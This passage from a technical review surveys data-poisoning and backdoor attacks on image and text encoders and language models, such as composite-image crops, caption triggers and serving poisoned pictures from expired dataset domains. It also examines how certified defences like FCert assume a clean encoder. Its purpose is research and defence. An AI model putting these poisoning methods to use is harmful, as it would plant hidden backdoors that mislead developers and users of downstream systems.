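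The position of the patch also matters. With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch fixed in the top left corner had a clear effect, while a patch in random positions had almost none. Above about 300 pairs, random positions worked much better, and the trigger then worked wherever it appeared in the picture. Larger models were easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

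### Better captions and triggers in text

A caption that contains the right word may be mostly about something else, such as the house that a basketball hoop is attached to. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that prefers captions whose background is also close to the target class in CLIP's text space. To represent the background, the attack tries deleting every combination of a few words from each candidate caption and keeps the remainder that best fits the picture while having least to do with the class.

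Good captions can be scarce. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than the 30 good ones that an attack needs. ToxicTextCLIP therefore trains a small language model to write more.

Yao and colleagues picked 24 pictures, gave each a random target class, and added 35 captions per picture to a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 pictures, compared with 15 for an earlier caption attack. On a million pairs from a different web dataset, it succeeded on 22.

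They also planted backdoors with the trigger in the text. The attacker gives pictures of boats captions about other things and adds a rare word such as "zx" to each caption. With 20 pictures and five captions for each, a search query containing "zx" returned a boat picture first about 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a clean model. This backdoor is a danger for image search but less of a threat to a classifier that puts a head on the image encoder, because such a classifier never receives text. The attack on chosen pictures can affect that classifier because it changes the pictures' vectors.

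### Why images alone are harder to poison

With CLIP, the attacker supplies both the image and the caption of a false pair. SimCLR and similar methods make both views in a pair by randomly cropping and recolouring one picture, so adding a trigger to a picture of a dog only trains the encoder to match two views of that picture. To connect the trigger with a target class, the attacker has to put the trigger and an object of that class in the same picture and rely on random cropping to capture the trigger in one view and the object in the other.

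Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest version, now known as SSL-Backdoor, in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They chose one class, such as Rottweilers, from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and pasted a coloured 50 × 50 patch at random positions on half of its pictures. This altered about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the data. They then pretrained encoders on the poisoned dataset and trained a linear head on clean labelled images.

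With MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, the head wrongly assigned 461 of about 5,000 triggered test images to the target class, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. With BYOL, which matches two variants of an image but uses no negatives, the number rose from 15 to 1,442. These are averages over ten combinations of class and trigger, and BYOL's results ranged from 289 to 3,682. The attack had little effect on two older methods that don't match variants of an image, though those methods produced much less accurate classifiers.

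Saha and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in only one of an image's two variants, so training pulls the trigger's representation towards the dog's. But when they tested this by showing the trigger in only one variant, the number of wrongly assigned images fell from 461 to 52. They therefore favour the second explanation, which is that the encoder learns to detect the patch because it looks the same in both variants and makes them easy to match. Since the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder comes to treat it as another feature of Rottweilers.

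CTRL, introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), applies the same idea with a trigger that people can't easily see. It separates a picture's brightness from its colour and strengthens particular frequencies in the colour part, to which human eyes are less sensitive. The pattern extends across the image, so it is likely to survive cropping. The attacker can use a faint version in the poisoned training pictures to avoid notice and a stronger one at test time to make the attack more reliable.

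Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, set out the reasoning behind CTRL. Suppose the encoder's output for a triggered picture is roughly a mixture, (1 − *β*)*q* + *βt*, of the picture's own features *q* and the trigger's features *t*. If *q*′ and *t*′ are the corresponding features in the second variant, the similarity that training tries to raise is

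$$(1-\beta)^2\, q \cdot q' + \beta^2\, t \cdot t' + \beta(1-\beta)\,(q \cdot t' + t \cdot q')$$

The first term depends only on the picture, and the second only on the trigger. The last term grows when the trigger's features resemble those of the target class, so training pushes these two sets of features closer together. Real encoders don't combine features this neatly, so the formula is only a rough approximation.

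### Using the crops to make false pairs

In both SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the two variants of a poisoned picture usually show some of the dog, so the encoder can match them using the dog alone, without the trigger. This weakness may also explain why the trigger had so little effect when it appeared in only one variant. Other attacks avoid it by building composite pictures, in which one crop can show the trigger or the attacker's chosen image and the other can show the target class.

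Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, started with targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. The attacker takes the picture to be misclassified and joins it to a picture from the target class, side by side or one above the other. Suppose that they are side by side and that a crop takes up a fraction *a* of the composite's width, with *a* below one half. The crop lies entirely within the left half with probability (½ − *a*)/(1 − *a*), and the same goes for the right half. Two independent crops of this width therefore land on opposite sides with probability

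$$2\left(\frac{\tfrac12 - a}{1-a}\right)^2$$

If two random crops are each a quarter as wide as the composite, the chance that one falls entirely within the target picture and the other entirely within the reference picture is 2/9, or about 22%. When this happens, the training code treats the two pictures as views of the same thing and makes their embeddings more similar. A crop wider than half the composite always includes part of both pictures.

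Liu and colleagues added 500 composites (1%) to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pretraining images, then trained heads for three other tasks. The chosen picture received the chosen label in eight of ten trials on STL10, nine of ten on face-mask detection and five of ten on satellite images. Using all four arrangements of the two pictures worked better than using only one, which succeeded in four to six trials on STL10. When the full ImageNet dataset was used for pretraining, the attack still succeeded in seven of ten trials on the face-mask task.

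CorruptEncoder, published in 2024, uses the same method to plant a backdoor. The attacker cuts out an object of the target class, places it in the corner of a background picture about twice its size and puts the trigger near the middle of the remaining area. According to Dai and colleagues, this layout maximises the chance that one crop contains only the object and the other contains the trigger. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, adds more pictures to keep the object close to the centre of its own class.

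Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that these attacks leave out half of what BadEncoder does. A triggered picture of a panda still looks like a panda, and the head may label it accordingly. Let *w* be the encoder's output for the triggered panda and *u* the unit vector for a picture of the target class. Split *w* into a part along *u*, of length *α* (assumed positive), and a remainder *w*<sub>⊥</sub> at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

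$$\cos(w, u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert w_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

Training can raise the similarity by increasing *α* or by shrinking *w*<sub>⊥</sub>, which holds the panda's features. BadEncoder maximises the similarity directly and so does both. A poisoned dataset trains the encoder to discard the panda's features only if the dataset contains triggered pictures of pandas and other unrelated things.

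Noisy Alignment therefore places the trigger in the centre of an unrelated picture and joins it to an equally large picture of the target class. When the two crops land on opposite sides, the encoder is trained to match, for example, a panda picture containing the trigger with a picture of a Rottweiler. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a side-by-side layout and random square crops, this pairing is most likely when the pictures touch and the trigger is centred in its picture.

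They compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images. For each attack, they trained a linear head on the frozen encoder. SimSiam, like BYOL, uses no negative pairs. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CTRL | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
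| Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |

BadEncoder, whose attacker controls the training, scored between 94% and 98% in the same test. Noisy Alignment scored slightly above BadEncoder's 94.2% with SimSiam, but well below BadEncoder's 95.1% with SimCLR.

There is good evidence that the attack depends on cropping. When Chen and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, so that no crop could fit inside one half, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. But developers can't simply rule out small crops, because the encoder relies on them to learn about objects. Its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9% under the same requirement.

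Using unrelated pictures also makes poisoning CLIP more effective. When Chen and colleagues paired captions of the target class with triggered pictures of that class, the attack's success rate was 87.1%. The rate rose to 100% when the triggered pictures showed other things.

### Do the image-only attacks hold up?

Dai and colleagues re-ran six image-only attacks in a single set-up. They pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 1% and "truck" as the target class, using the same four training methods as in the table. With ten classes, chance would produce a success rate of about 10%.

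PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder never rose above that level. SSL-Backdoor ranged from 13% to 39%. CTRL reached 97.9% with SimCLR and 93.2% with SimSiam, but stayed at chance with MoCo v2. Noisy Alignment exceeded 88% with every training method. On ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL failed almost completely, while Noisy Alignment reached about 85% with MoCo v2 and nearly 100% with the other training methods.

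Dai and colleagues attribute the two complete failures to the choice of target class. In their view, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder assume that the target class is absent from the pretraining data, so the encoder can learn to link the class to the attacker's pictures alone. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean pictures of trucks, which interfere with the false association. If this is right, it greatly limits both attacks, because a large web dataset contains pictures of almost any class an attacker might choose.

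The original results for PoisonedEncoder don't fit this explanation well. Liu and colleagues also pretrained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL10, their main downstream task, yet the attack succeeded in every trial for most target classes. The one STL10 class missing from CIFAR-10, "monkey", should have been the easiest target, but its success rate was 0.56, the second lowest. Liu and colleagues attributed the low rate to the classifier, which was poor at recognising monkeys and dogs in general. BadEncoder likewise fails when the classifier doesn't recognise the reference image.

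A difference in what the two groups measured may explain more. PoisonedEncoder has no trigger and moves only particular pictures the attacker has chosen. Comparing results with a 10% chance level makes sense for a trigger tested on many images. If Dai and colleagues scored PoisonedEncoder that way, we would expect a result near chance even if the attack works as designed. This wouldn't explain why CorruptEncoder failed, because it does use a trigger. But Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 20% to 55% for its improved version on ImageNet-100, so it doesn't fail everywhere.

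Some of the other failures probably come from the experimental settings. Dai and colleagues attribute SSL-Backdoor's failure on ImageNet-100 to its fixed-size patch, which covers a much smaller share of a 224 × 224 image than of a 32 × 32 one. Saha's group used a 50 × 50 patch and got the success rates of 34% to 70% in the table above. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) reports that the original CTRL experiments used ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64 × 64. CTRL is also sensitive to blurring, a common step in contrastive training. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 22.0% with blurring and 81.1% without it.

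A high success rate can also overstate the effect of poisoning. BLTO, the sixth attack, trains a network to generate its trigger, and Dai and colleagues found that its success rate exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 with every training method. But when Chen and colleagues added BLTO's triggers to test images and ran them through clean encoders, 80–90% of the images still received the target label, because the trigger closely resembles the target class.

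Noisy Alignment is the best evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor through images alone, because a second group reproduced it on two datasets. The older attacks work in some settings, but a developer's choice of resolution, blurring or training method can stop them. All of these experiments poisoned 0.5% or 1% of a small dataset, at least 50 times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed for CLIP.

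### Getting the examples into a real dataset

All of this assumes that the poisoned examples end up in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could ensure this. Publishers usually release large image datasets as lists of web addresses and captions, because of copyright and storage costs. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and anyone who buys one can serve new images from the old addresses.

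In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-caption pairs, for $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.08% of Conceptual Captions. The Conceptual Captions share is more than 2,600 pictures, well above the 300 that a backdoor needed. People were still downloading both datasets, LAION-400M at least ten times a month and Conceptual Captions at least 29 times.

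This attacker can replace the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To poison CLIP, the attacker looks for expired addresses whose captions already mention the target class and serves the chosen picture there. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on the result. The model assigned the chosen picture to the target class in 60% of cases. A second simulated attack, meant to make an image filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

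They also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, which would suggest that someone had already done this. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions and none in LAION-400M. The one they found belonged to a company that shows advertisements on unused domains. The search covered only purchased domains, so it provides little evidence about whether people had posted poisoned pictures on ordinary sites before anyone compiled the list.

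Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six adopted the integrity checks they recommended. With these checks, the list includes a cryptographic hash of each picture, which works like the checksum of an encoder file, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper came without hashes.

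Enforcing hashes also discards many harmless pictures, because websites resize and recompress their pictures all the time. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had visibly or subtly changed since the dataset's release the year before. A developer who insisted on exact matches would lose at least 45% of the data. Hashes also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the list was made, so developers would have to catch it by filtering out suspicious pairs.

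An attacker poisoning an image-only encoder doesn't need to find suitable captions. But poisoning 0.5% of the data, which took 650 pictures on ImageNet-100, would take about 2 million on LAION-400M, ten times the number that $1,000 was shown to buy. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, 650 might still be enough.

### Count or fraction?

The most thorough test of this used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but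 none did with 100.

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the backdoor remained as effective. The success of a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

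This is plausibly because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. More clean text spreads the poisoned documents out but doesn't contradict them. However, Souly and colleagues found that a long run of purely clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also tested only simple behaviours.

These results are for language models. The closest test on encoders is earlier and much smaller. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. To save computation, they measured how similar triggered images were to each other, which predicts how often a classifier gives them the same label. With 300 poisoned pairs, dataset size made almost no difference. With 75, the backdoor stayed strong in datasets of up to a million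 pairs but weakened at two and three million. Once there are enough poisoned pairs, their number therefore seems to matter more than the size of the dataset, but the number needed may rise as the dataset grows. The original CLIP's training set was more than 100 times larger than the largest in this test.

Targeted poisoning looks less favourable to the attacker. Carlini and Terzis achieved a 40% success rate with three poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, but needed 15 pairs for a 20% success rate in a dataset of 15 million. On LAION-400M, 1,000 pictures gave 60%. These are 0.0001%, 0.0001% and 0.00025% of the data, which is closer to a constant fraction than a constant count. The comparison is rough, because the datasets and models differ, the LAION attacker couldn't write captions and nobody looked for the smallest number that would work there. But there is reason to expect targeted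 poisoning to need more pairs in a larger dataset. A chosen photograph of a dog resembles many clean photographs of dogs with accurate captions, and a larger dataset has more of these to counteract the poisoned pairs.

For image-only encoders, Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough in a much larger dataset. Their experiment on the full ImageNet gives only weak support for this. They put the trigger on every Rottweiler, about 1,300 pictures or 0.1% of the data. The head labelled about 2% of triggered test images "Rottweiler", compared with 9% on ImageNet-100 with half as many poisoned pictures. Many of the other triggered images were labelled as similar breeds such as the Dobermann, which ImageNet-100 mostly lacks, so the backdoor was stronger than the 2% suggests. The experiment changed the number of classes, the number of poisoned pictures and the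 size of the dataset at once, so it can't separate the effect of how many pictures were poisoned from the effect of what fraction they made up.

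## Which published certificates assume that the encoder is clean?

The main certificates for classifiers built on a pretrained encoder all require that encoder to be clean. Some of the papers state this assumption explicitly, and in others it follows from which data the attacker is allowed to change. The assumption is deliberate, since Jinyuan Jia, the first author of BadEncoder, is also an author of five of the certification papers discussed below. Researchers accept it because a good encoder makes certificates far larger.

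### Votes on pretrained features

The assumption first appeared in a side experiment by Jia and colleagues. Their bagging certificate works with any learning algorithm, and they trained networks from scratch for their main results. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 test using features from Inception-v3, an image classifier that others had pretrained on ImageNet. Certified accuracy rose significantly, with samples of only 100 images. They state that they assume the pretrained classifier is not poisoned.

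Jia and colleagues were more cautious in their later paper on nearest neighbours. They pointed out that a pretrained model may itself be poisoned, so their main results use histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each part of an image. A fixed formula computes these features, so there is no training data for an attacker to poison. They used CLIP only in a separate experiment, again assuming that it was clean. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 examples, CLIP's features improved certified accuracy by 43.0%.

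Avoiding a pretrained encoder is therefore possible, but it greatly reduces both accuracy and certified poisoning size. Liu and colleagues compared the same two kinds of features in a nearest-neighbour classifier for CIFAR-10. With edge histograms, the classifier was 32.7% accurate and had an average certified poisoning size of 164.2. With CLIP, the figures were 86.5% and 929.4. They chose the number of neighbours to maximise the certified size, which lowers accuracy, so a user could get a more accurate edge-based classifier by accepting weaker certificates.

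Liu and colleagues devoted their study to this benefit, asking how much a clean, high-quality encoder helps. They assume in their threat model that the encoder was pretrained on public data "in non-adversarial settings". They acknowledge that attackers can poison encoders but call the matter "beyond the scope of our work".

For bagging, they trained the voting classifiers in three ways. Their introduction gives average certified sizes on STL10 of 1.3 for linear classifiers on raw pixels, 2.8 for deep networks trained from scratch, and 68.8 for linear heads on CLIP. Their results table has somewhat different figures, shown here with each ensemble's accuracy when there is no attack. The averages cover only the test images that the ensemble classifies correctly.

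| Voting classifiers | STL10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on pixels | 35.2% accurate, size 3.7 | 35.8%, 21.2 | 7.1%, 0.001 |
| Network from scratch | 55.9%, 5.0 | 56.6%, 20.7 | 7.2%, 0.06 |
| Linear head on CLIP | 97.9%, 70.3 | 90.7%, 359.0 | 62.9%, 19.5 |

By either set of figures, CLIP made the average STL10 certificate at least 14 times as large as training from scratch did.

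The reason is that the bagging condition gives larger certificates for smaller samples, but only if the voters still agree, and networks trained from scratch on 50 images usually don't. CLIP already separates the classes well, so a linear head can learn a good boundary from a few dozen images. Suppose there are 5,000 training images, as in STL10, and the gap in vote probability is 0.9. The condition then certifies against up to five modified images if each voter needs a sample of 500 to achieve that gap, and up to 59 if 50 are enough.

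None of these sizes includes changes to CLIP's training data. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude the examples used to pretrain the encoder from their certified size, because they are studying the security of the classifier.

All 1,000 voters also depend on the same encoder. Sharing it saves computation and storage, since the user computes each test image's features once and stores only the small heads, which took 21.5 megabytes in total. Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a separate copy of CLIP for every voter. The copies took up 338 gigabytes and raised the average certificate only from 70.3 to 71.0. The voters still depend on CLIP in this setup, because every copy starts from the same weights.

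### FCert: a certificate for a handful of examples

Few-shot classification relies on the encoder even more heavily. The user may have only five labelled images per class, called support examples, so almost all the information about what images have in common comes from pretraining. A single bad support example can also do a lot of damage. ProtoNet, a common few-shot method, picks the class whose support examples have the average feature vector nearest to that of the test image, and one extreme vector can move that average a long way.

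The attacker can do this with a correctly labelled picture. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a cat until its features match those of a particular dog picture. A person checking the support set would see a cat labelled "cat", but the classifier would probably label the dog picture "cat" too.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) is a classifier whose predictions come with a certificate against any attack on the support set within a given budget. The attacker knows every support example, the algorithm and all the encoder's weights, but can change only support examples. The budget is *T* examples in every class for an individual attack, or *T* in total for a group attack.

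Let *E* be the encoder, *x* the test image and *x<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* the support examples of class *c*, of which there are *K*. FCert computes the distance between *E*(*x*) and each *E*(*x<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>*) and sorts the distances for each class from smallest to largest:

$$d_1^c \leq d_2^c \leq \dots \leq d_K^c$$

It then discards the *K*′ smallest and *K*′ largest and averages the rest:

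$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c$$

The prediction is the class with the smallest *R<sup>c</sup>*. By default, *K*′ is (*K* − 1)/2 rounded down, so with an odd number of examples only the median distance remains.

The certificate comes from working out how far an attacker can move this trimmed average. Suppose the attacker changes *T* examples in a class, with *T* no larger than *K*′. To make the class look as distant as possible, the best strategy is to take the *T* nearest examples and turn them into the *T* farthest. The averaging window then covers distances *T* places further up the original list. To make a class look as close as possible, the attacker does the reverse. The upper and lower bounds are therefore

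$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c, \qquad \underline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^c$$

If *T* exceeds *K*′, trimming cannot remove all the altered distances, so the attacker can make the average as large as they like.

For an individual attack, the predicted class *y* is safe whenever

$$\overline{R}^y(T) < \min_{c \neq y} \underline{R}^c(T).$$

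In a group attack, the attacker has to divide the budget *T* between classes. The proof covers every way of splitting *T* between the predicted class and one rival, because changing examples of a third class would not help the attacker.

For example, with five support images per class and *K*′ = 2, the dog images might lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the test image, and the cat images at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The medians are 3 and 7, so the prediction is "dog". If the attacker changes one image in each class, the dog median can rise to 4 and the cat median can fall to 6, but the prediction is still "dog". Two changes in each class can bring both medians to 5, so the certified size for an individual attack is 1.

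Wang and colleagues also prove that this size is tight: with one more change, some attack on the support set produces a different label or a tie. In the example, the attacker can do this with copies of images already in the support set, replacing the dog images at 3 and 4 with copies of the dog image at 5, and the cat images at 6 and 7 with copies of the cat image at 5. The distances become 1, 2, 5, 5, 5 for dogs and 5, 5, 5, 8, 9 for cats, which is a tie. Certifying more changes for this classifier would therefore require further assumptions about the data or the attacker.

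The bounds and the tightness result both assume a fixed encoder. The proof works because images the attacker hasn't touched keep their original distances. Replacing a clean encoder with a poisoned one can change all the distances, and trimming a few of them doesn't protect against that.

In experiments with CLIP and with DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, FCert was about as accurate as standard few-shot methods when there was no attack. Its certified accuracy, which holds under every attack within the budget, was higher than the standard methods' measured accuracy under one feature-collision attack. Building the classifier with CLIP took about 8 milliseconds, compared with 284 milliseconds for bagging. The tests were small, with 100 test images in the standard five-class setting.

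### Why FCert's authors trust the provider

In their discussion of limitations, Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted party, such as OpenAI, Meta or Google, has pretrained and shared the model, and that no malicious third party has altered its weights. They mention attacks on pretraining data and leave few-shot certificates for a compromised model to future work.

They also argue that these attacks matter less for their purpose, because targeted poisoning can change the features of only a few chosen inputs and they want a lower bound on accuracy over many. They cite one attack that degrades an encoder on inputs in general, but it requires the attacker to compromise the entire pretraining dataset, which they consider less realistic.

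This is a fair defence of certified accuracy as an average, which hardly changes if an attacker has targeted one image in 10,000. But a user may care most about the input the attacker chose, and a certificate for that input no longer rules out the attacker's label. The argument also doesn't cover backdoors, which can affect any image that carries the trigger. Wang and colleagues treat backdoors separately, as attacks on both training and test data, and also leave them to future work.

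Trusting the provider also doesn't protect against poisoned web data. Wang and colleagues' released code installs CLIP directly from OpenAI's repository, which rules out a tampered copy but not a flaw that CLIP learned from poisoned data without OpenAI's knowledge.

In some cases the user can't examine the encoder. Wang and colleagues also applied FCert to text, using feature vectors from Google's and OpenAI's online services, which return a vector for each text but don't give access to the weights. The proof still works because it needs only the distances between vectors, but the user has to trust that the vectors come from a clean model.

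### LeFCert and the text encoder

FCert ignores the sentences describing each class, which CLIP's zero-shot classifiers rely on. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, added this information in a method called LeFCert. Its score for class *c* is

$$R^c = \sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M} p_i^c + \frac{\lambda}{K-2M}\left(\sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M} q_i^c\right) d(f, t_c)$$

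and the class with the lowest score wins. The *p<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* are the sorted distances between the test image and the support images, as in FCert. The *q<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* are the sorted distances between the support images and the class's sentence. LeFCert trims *M* values from each end of both lists. The last factor is the distance between the test image's vector *f* and the sentence's vector *t<sub>c</sub>*. The second term therefore penalises classes whose sentence is far from the test image, and *λ* sets how much this counts. With *λ* = 0, the method reduces to FCert.

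The attacker in this threat model again knows everything about the model but can change only support examples. The proof shifts both averaging windows by *T* places, as in FCert, and keeps *d*(*f*, *t<sub>c</sub>*) fixed. That is correct for this attacker, who can't influence the test image or the sentence. But the distance is computed with CLIP's image and text encoders, so the certificate now depends on two pretrained networks.

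Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert with five classes and ten support images per class. When the attacker could change three support images in total, LeFCert's certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, was 96%, compared with 72% for FCert. It was 92% compared with 70% on a few-shot subset of ImageNet, and 84% compared with 66% on photographs of birds. Each result is for only 50 test images, so one image changes accuracy by two percentage points, but the gains are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all. When the attacker could change five support images, which is half of one class's examples, neither method certified any predictions.

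Much of the gain comes from adding information that the attacker is assumed to be unable to change, so the assumption matters more. False captions and the zero-shot version of BadEncoder both work by moving an image closer to the target class's sentence, which changes the distance that the proof holds fixed.

One variant, LeFCert-LD, also relies on a third network, a diffusion model trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. LeFCert-LD adds random noise to the images and uses the diffusion model to remove it. The method assumes a weaker attacker, who can make only small changes to each support image, so it can certify predictions against more changed images. On the ImageNet subset, it certified 48% of test images against seven changed examples, while the other methods certified none against seven examples changed without restriction. For two of the three image datasets, Lai and colleagues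 used a diffusion model that others had already trained. A user who did the same would also have to trust the supplier of that model.

### Votes on a shared language model

Ghitu and Wicker developed Targeted Partition Aggregation for generated text. It can calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular unwanted output, rather than only prove that an output can't change. This calculation is useful for text because many different answers may be harmless.

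Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment tested a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model while the original weights stay fixed. All 500 adapters used the same base, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about one billion parameters. They counted every other valid tool call as an unwanted output. The median certified size was 249, and the maximum possible with 500 votes is 250. An attacker would have to poison about 0.5% of the 50,000 examples to change a typical tool call.

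A certificate that close to the maximum requires almost all the voters to agree. A hundred examples could hardly teach a language model to use tools from scratch, so the base model must supply most of the ability. Before any fine-tuning, it chose the right tool 40% of the time, and the ensemble did so 67% of the time. But the shared base doesn't guarantee agreement. When Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 layers and adapted only the last three, accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

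The proof treats the 500 votes as separate because each adapter was trained on different examples. This correctly accounts for changes to the fine-tuning data. But all 500 adapters modify the same base model, so poisoning that model could influence every vote without changing any of the 50,000 examples.

Ghitu and Wicker don't state the assumption that the base model is clean as directly as Wang and colleagues do, but it follows from their threat model. The attacker can add or remove up to a fixed number of examples in the dataset used for training or further training. In the tool experiment, that dataset has 50,000 examples. In a second set of experiments, the models learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers, and Ghitu and Wicker say that their certificates are specific to changes in the preference data. They mention poisoned pretraining data and edited weights among the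 known attacks on language models, but their certificates in these experiments cover neither.

In a test against a real backdoor attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, ensemble voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. This is good evidence that voting helps against poisoned fine-tuning data in practice, even well beyond the certified budget. The attack didn't alter the base model, so we can't infer from this result how an ensemble would behave on a poisoned one.

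For text classification, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data into subsets and proves that a backdoor can't affect the prediction if its trigger is short enough. The guarantee applies to triggers in both the training texts and the test text, so it covers more than FCert does. But dividing the training data doesn't protect weights learned beforehand, so if the user starts from a pretrained language model, the part of the proof about poisoned examples doesn't cover that model's training data. Any protection against a backdoor in that model would have to come from the limit on triggers in the test text.

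### When the encoder can't be affected

Every voter can safely share an encoder in one setting, where the certificate covers only label flipping. In this setting, the attacker can change the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of Deep Partition Aggregation provides such a certificate. All the voters can learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among them.

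The training data *D* consists of inputs *X* and labels *Y*. A self-supervised method *A* produces the encoder from the inputs alone, so *E* = *A*(*X*). If the attacker can change only *Y* and the user fixes any randomness in training, *E* stays the same, and the certificate needs no separate assumption about the encoder. As long as the part of the data that an image is assigned to doesn't depend on its label, a flipped label affects only one vote and the usual voting rule applies.

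The voting certificate no longer holds if the attacker can alter even one image. The encoder learns from all the images, so one altered image could in principle change *E* and with it every vote. If 500 voters all agree, the voting rule certifies the prediction against 249 flipped labels but zero altered images. In practice, one image is unlikely to change that many votes, but the voting proof has to cover that possibility.

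Whether label flipping is a realistic threat depends on where the data comes from. A hospital that takes its own scans and pays an outside company to label them has good reason to worry more about the labels than the images. A developer who collects images from the web has at least as much reason to worry about the images, because strangers supplied them. Feature-collision attacks leave every label correct, and the attacks on SimCLR and similar methods work without labels.

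The argument also applies only if the user trains the encoder on the same protected inputs. It doesn't cover a user who downloads CLIP and certifies a head against flipped labels, because strangers could have influenced both the images and the captions that CLIP was trained on.

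## What does a fine-tuning certificate still guarantee if the encoder is poisoned?

A certificate for the fine-tuning data still holds when someone has poisoned the encoder, but the label it certifies may be wrong. If an image carries the attacker's trigger and the classifier gives it the attacker's label, the certificate guarantees that no change to the fine-tuning data within the certified limit would have altered that label.

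### The certificate with the encoder written out

Wang and colleagues write FCert's prediction for an input *x* as *M*(*x*; *D*, *g*), where *D* is the support set and *g* is the encoder. They then shorten this to *M*(*x*; *D*). The proof doesn't suffer, because *g* never changes in it, but a reader of the shorter version can easily forget that the encoder is there. With *g* restored, a certificate of size *k* is the statement

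$$M(x; D', g) = M(x; D, g) \quad \text{for every } D' \in B_k(D).$$

Voting certificates have the same form. Levine and Feizi's theorem assumes a fixed, deterministic base classifier, defined as the whole procedure that turns a training set and an input into a label. If that procedure uses a pretrained encoder, the theorem also assumes that the encoder's weights are fixed.

Both proofs require *g* to be deterministic, but not accurate or honestly trained. A user who swaps in a poisoned encoder and repeats the calculation therefore gets another valid certificate, possibly for a different label.

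The user wants more than this. Let *D*<sub>0</sub> and *g*<sub>0</sub> be the fine-tuning data and the encoder as they would have been without any attack, and let *y*(*x*) be the true label. The user hopes for a chain of three equalities:

$$M(x; D, g) = M(x; D_0, g) = M(x; D_0, g_0) = y(x)$$

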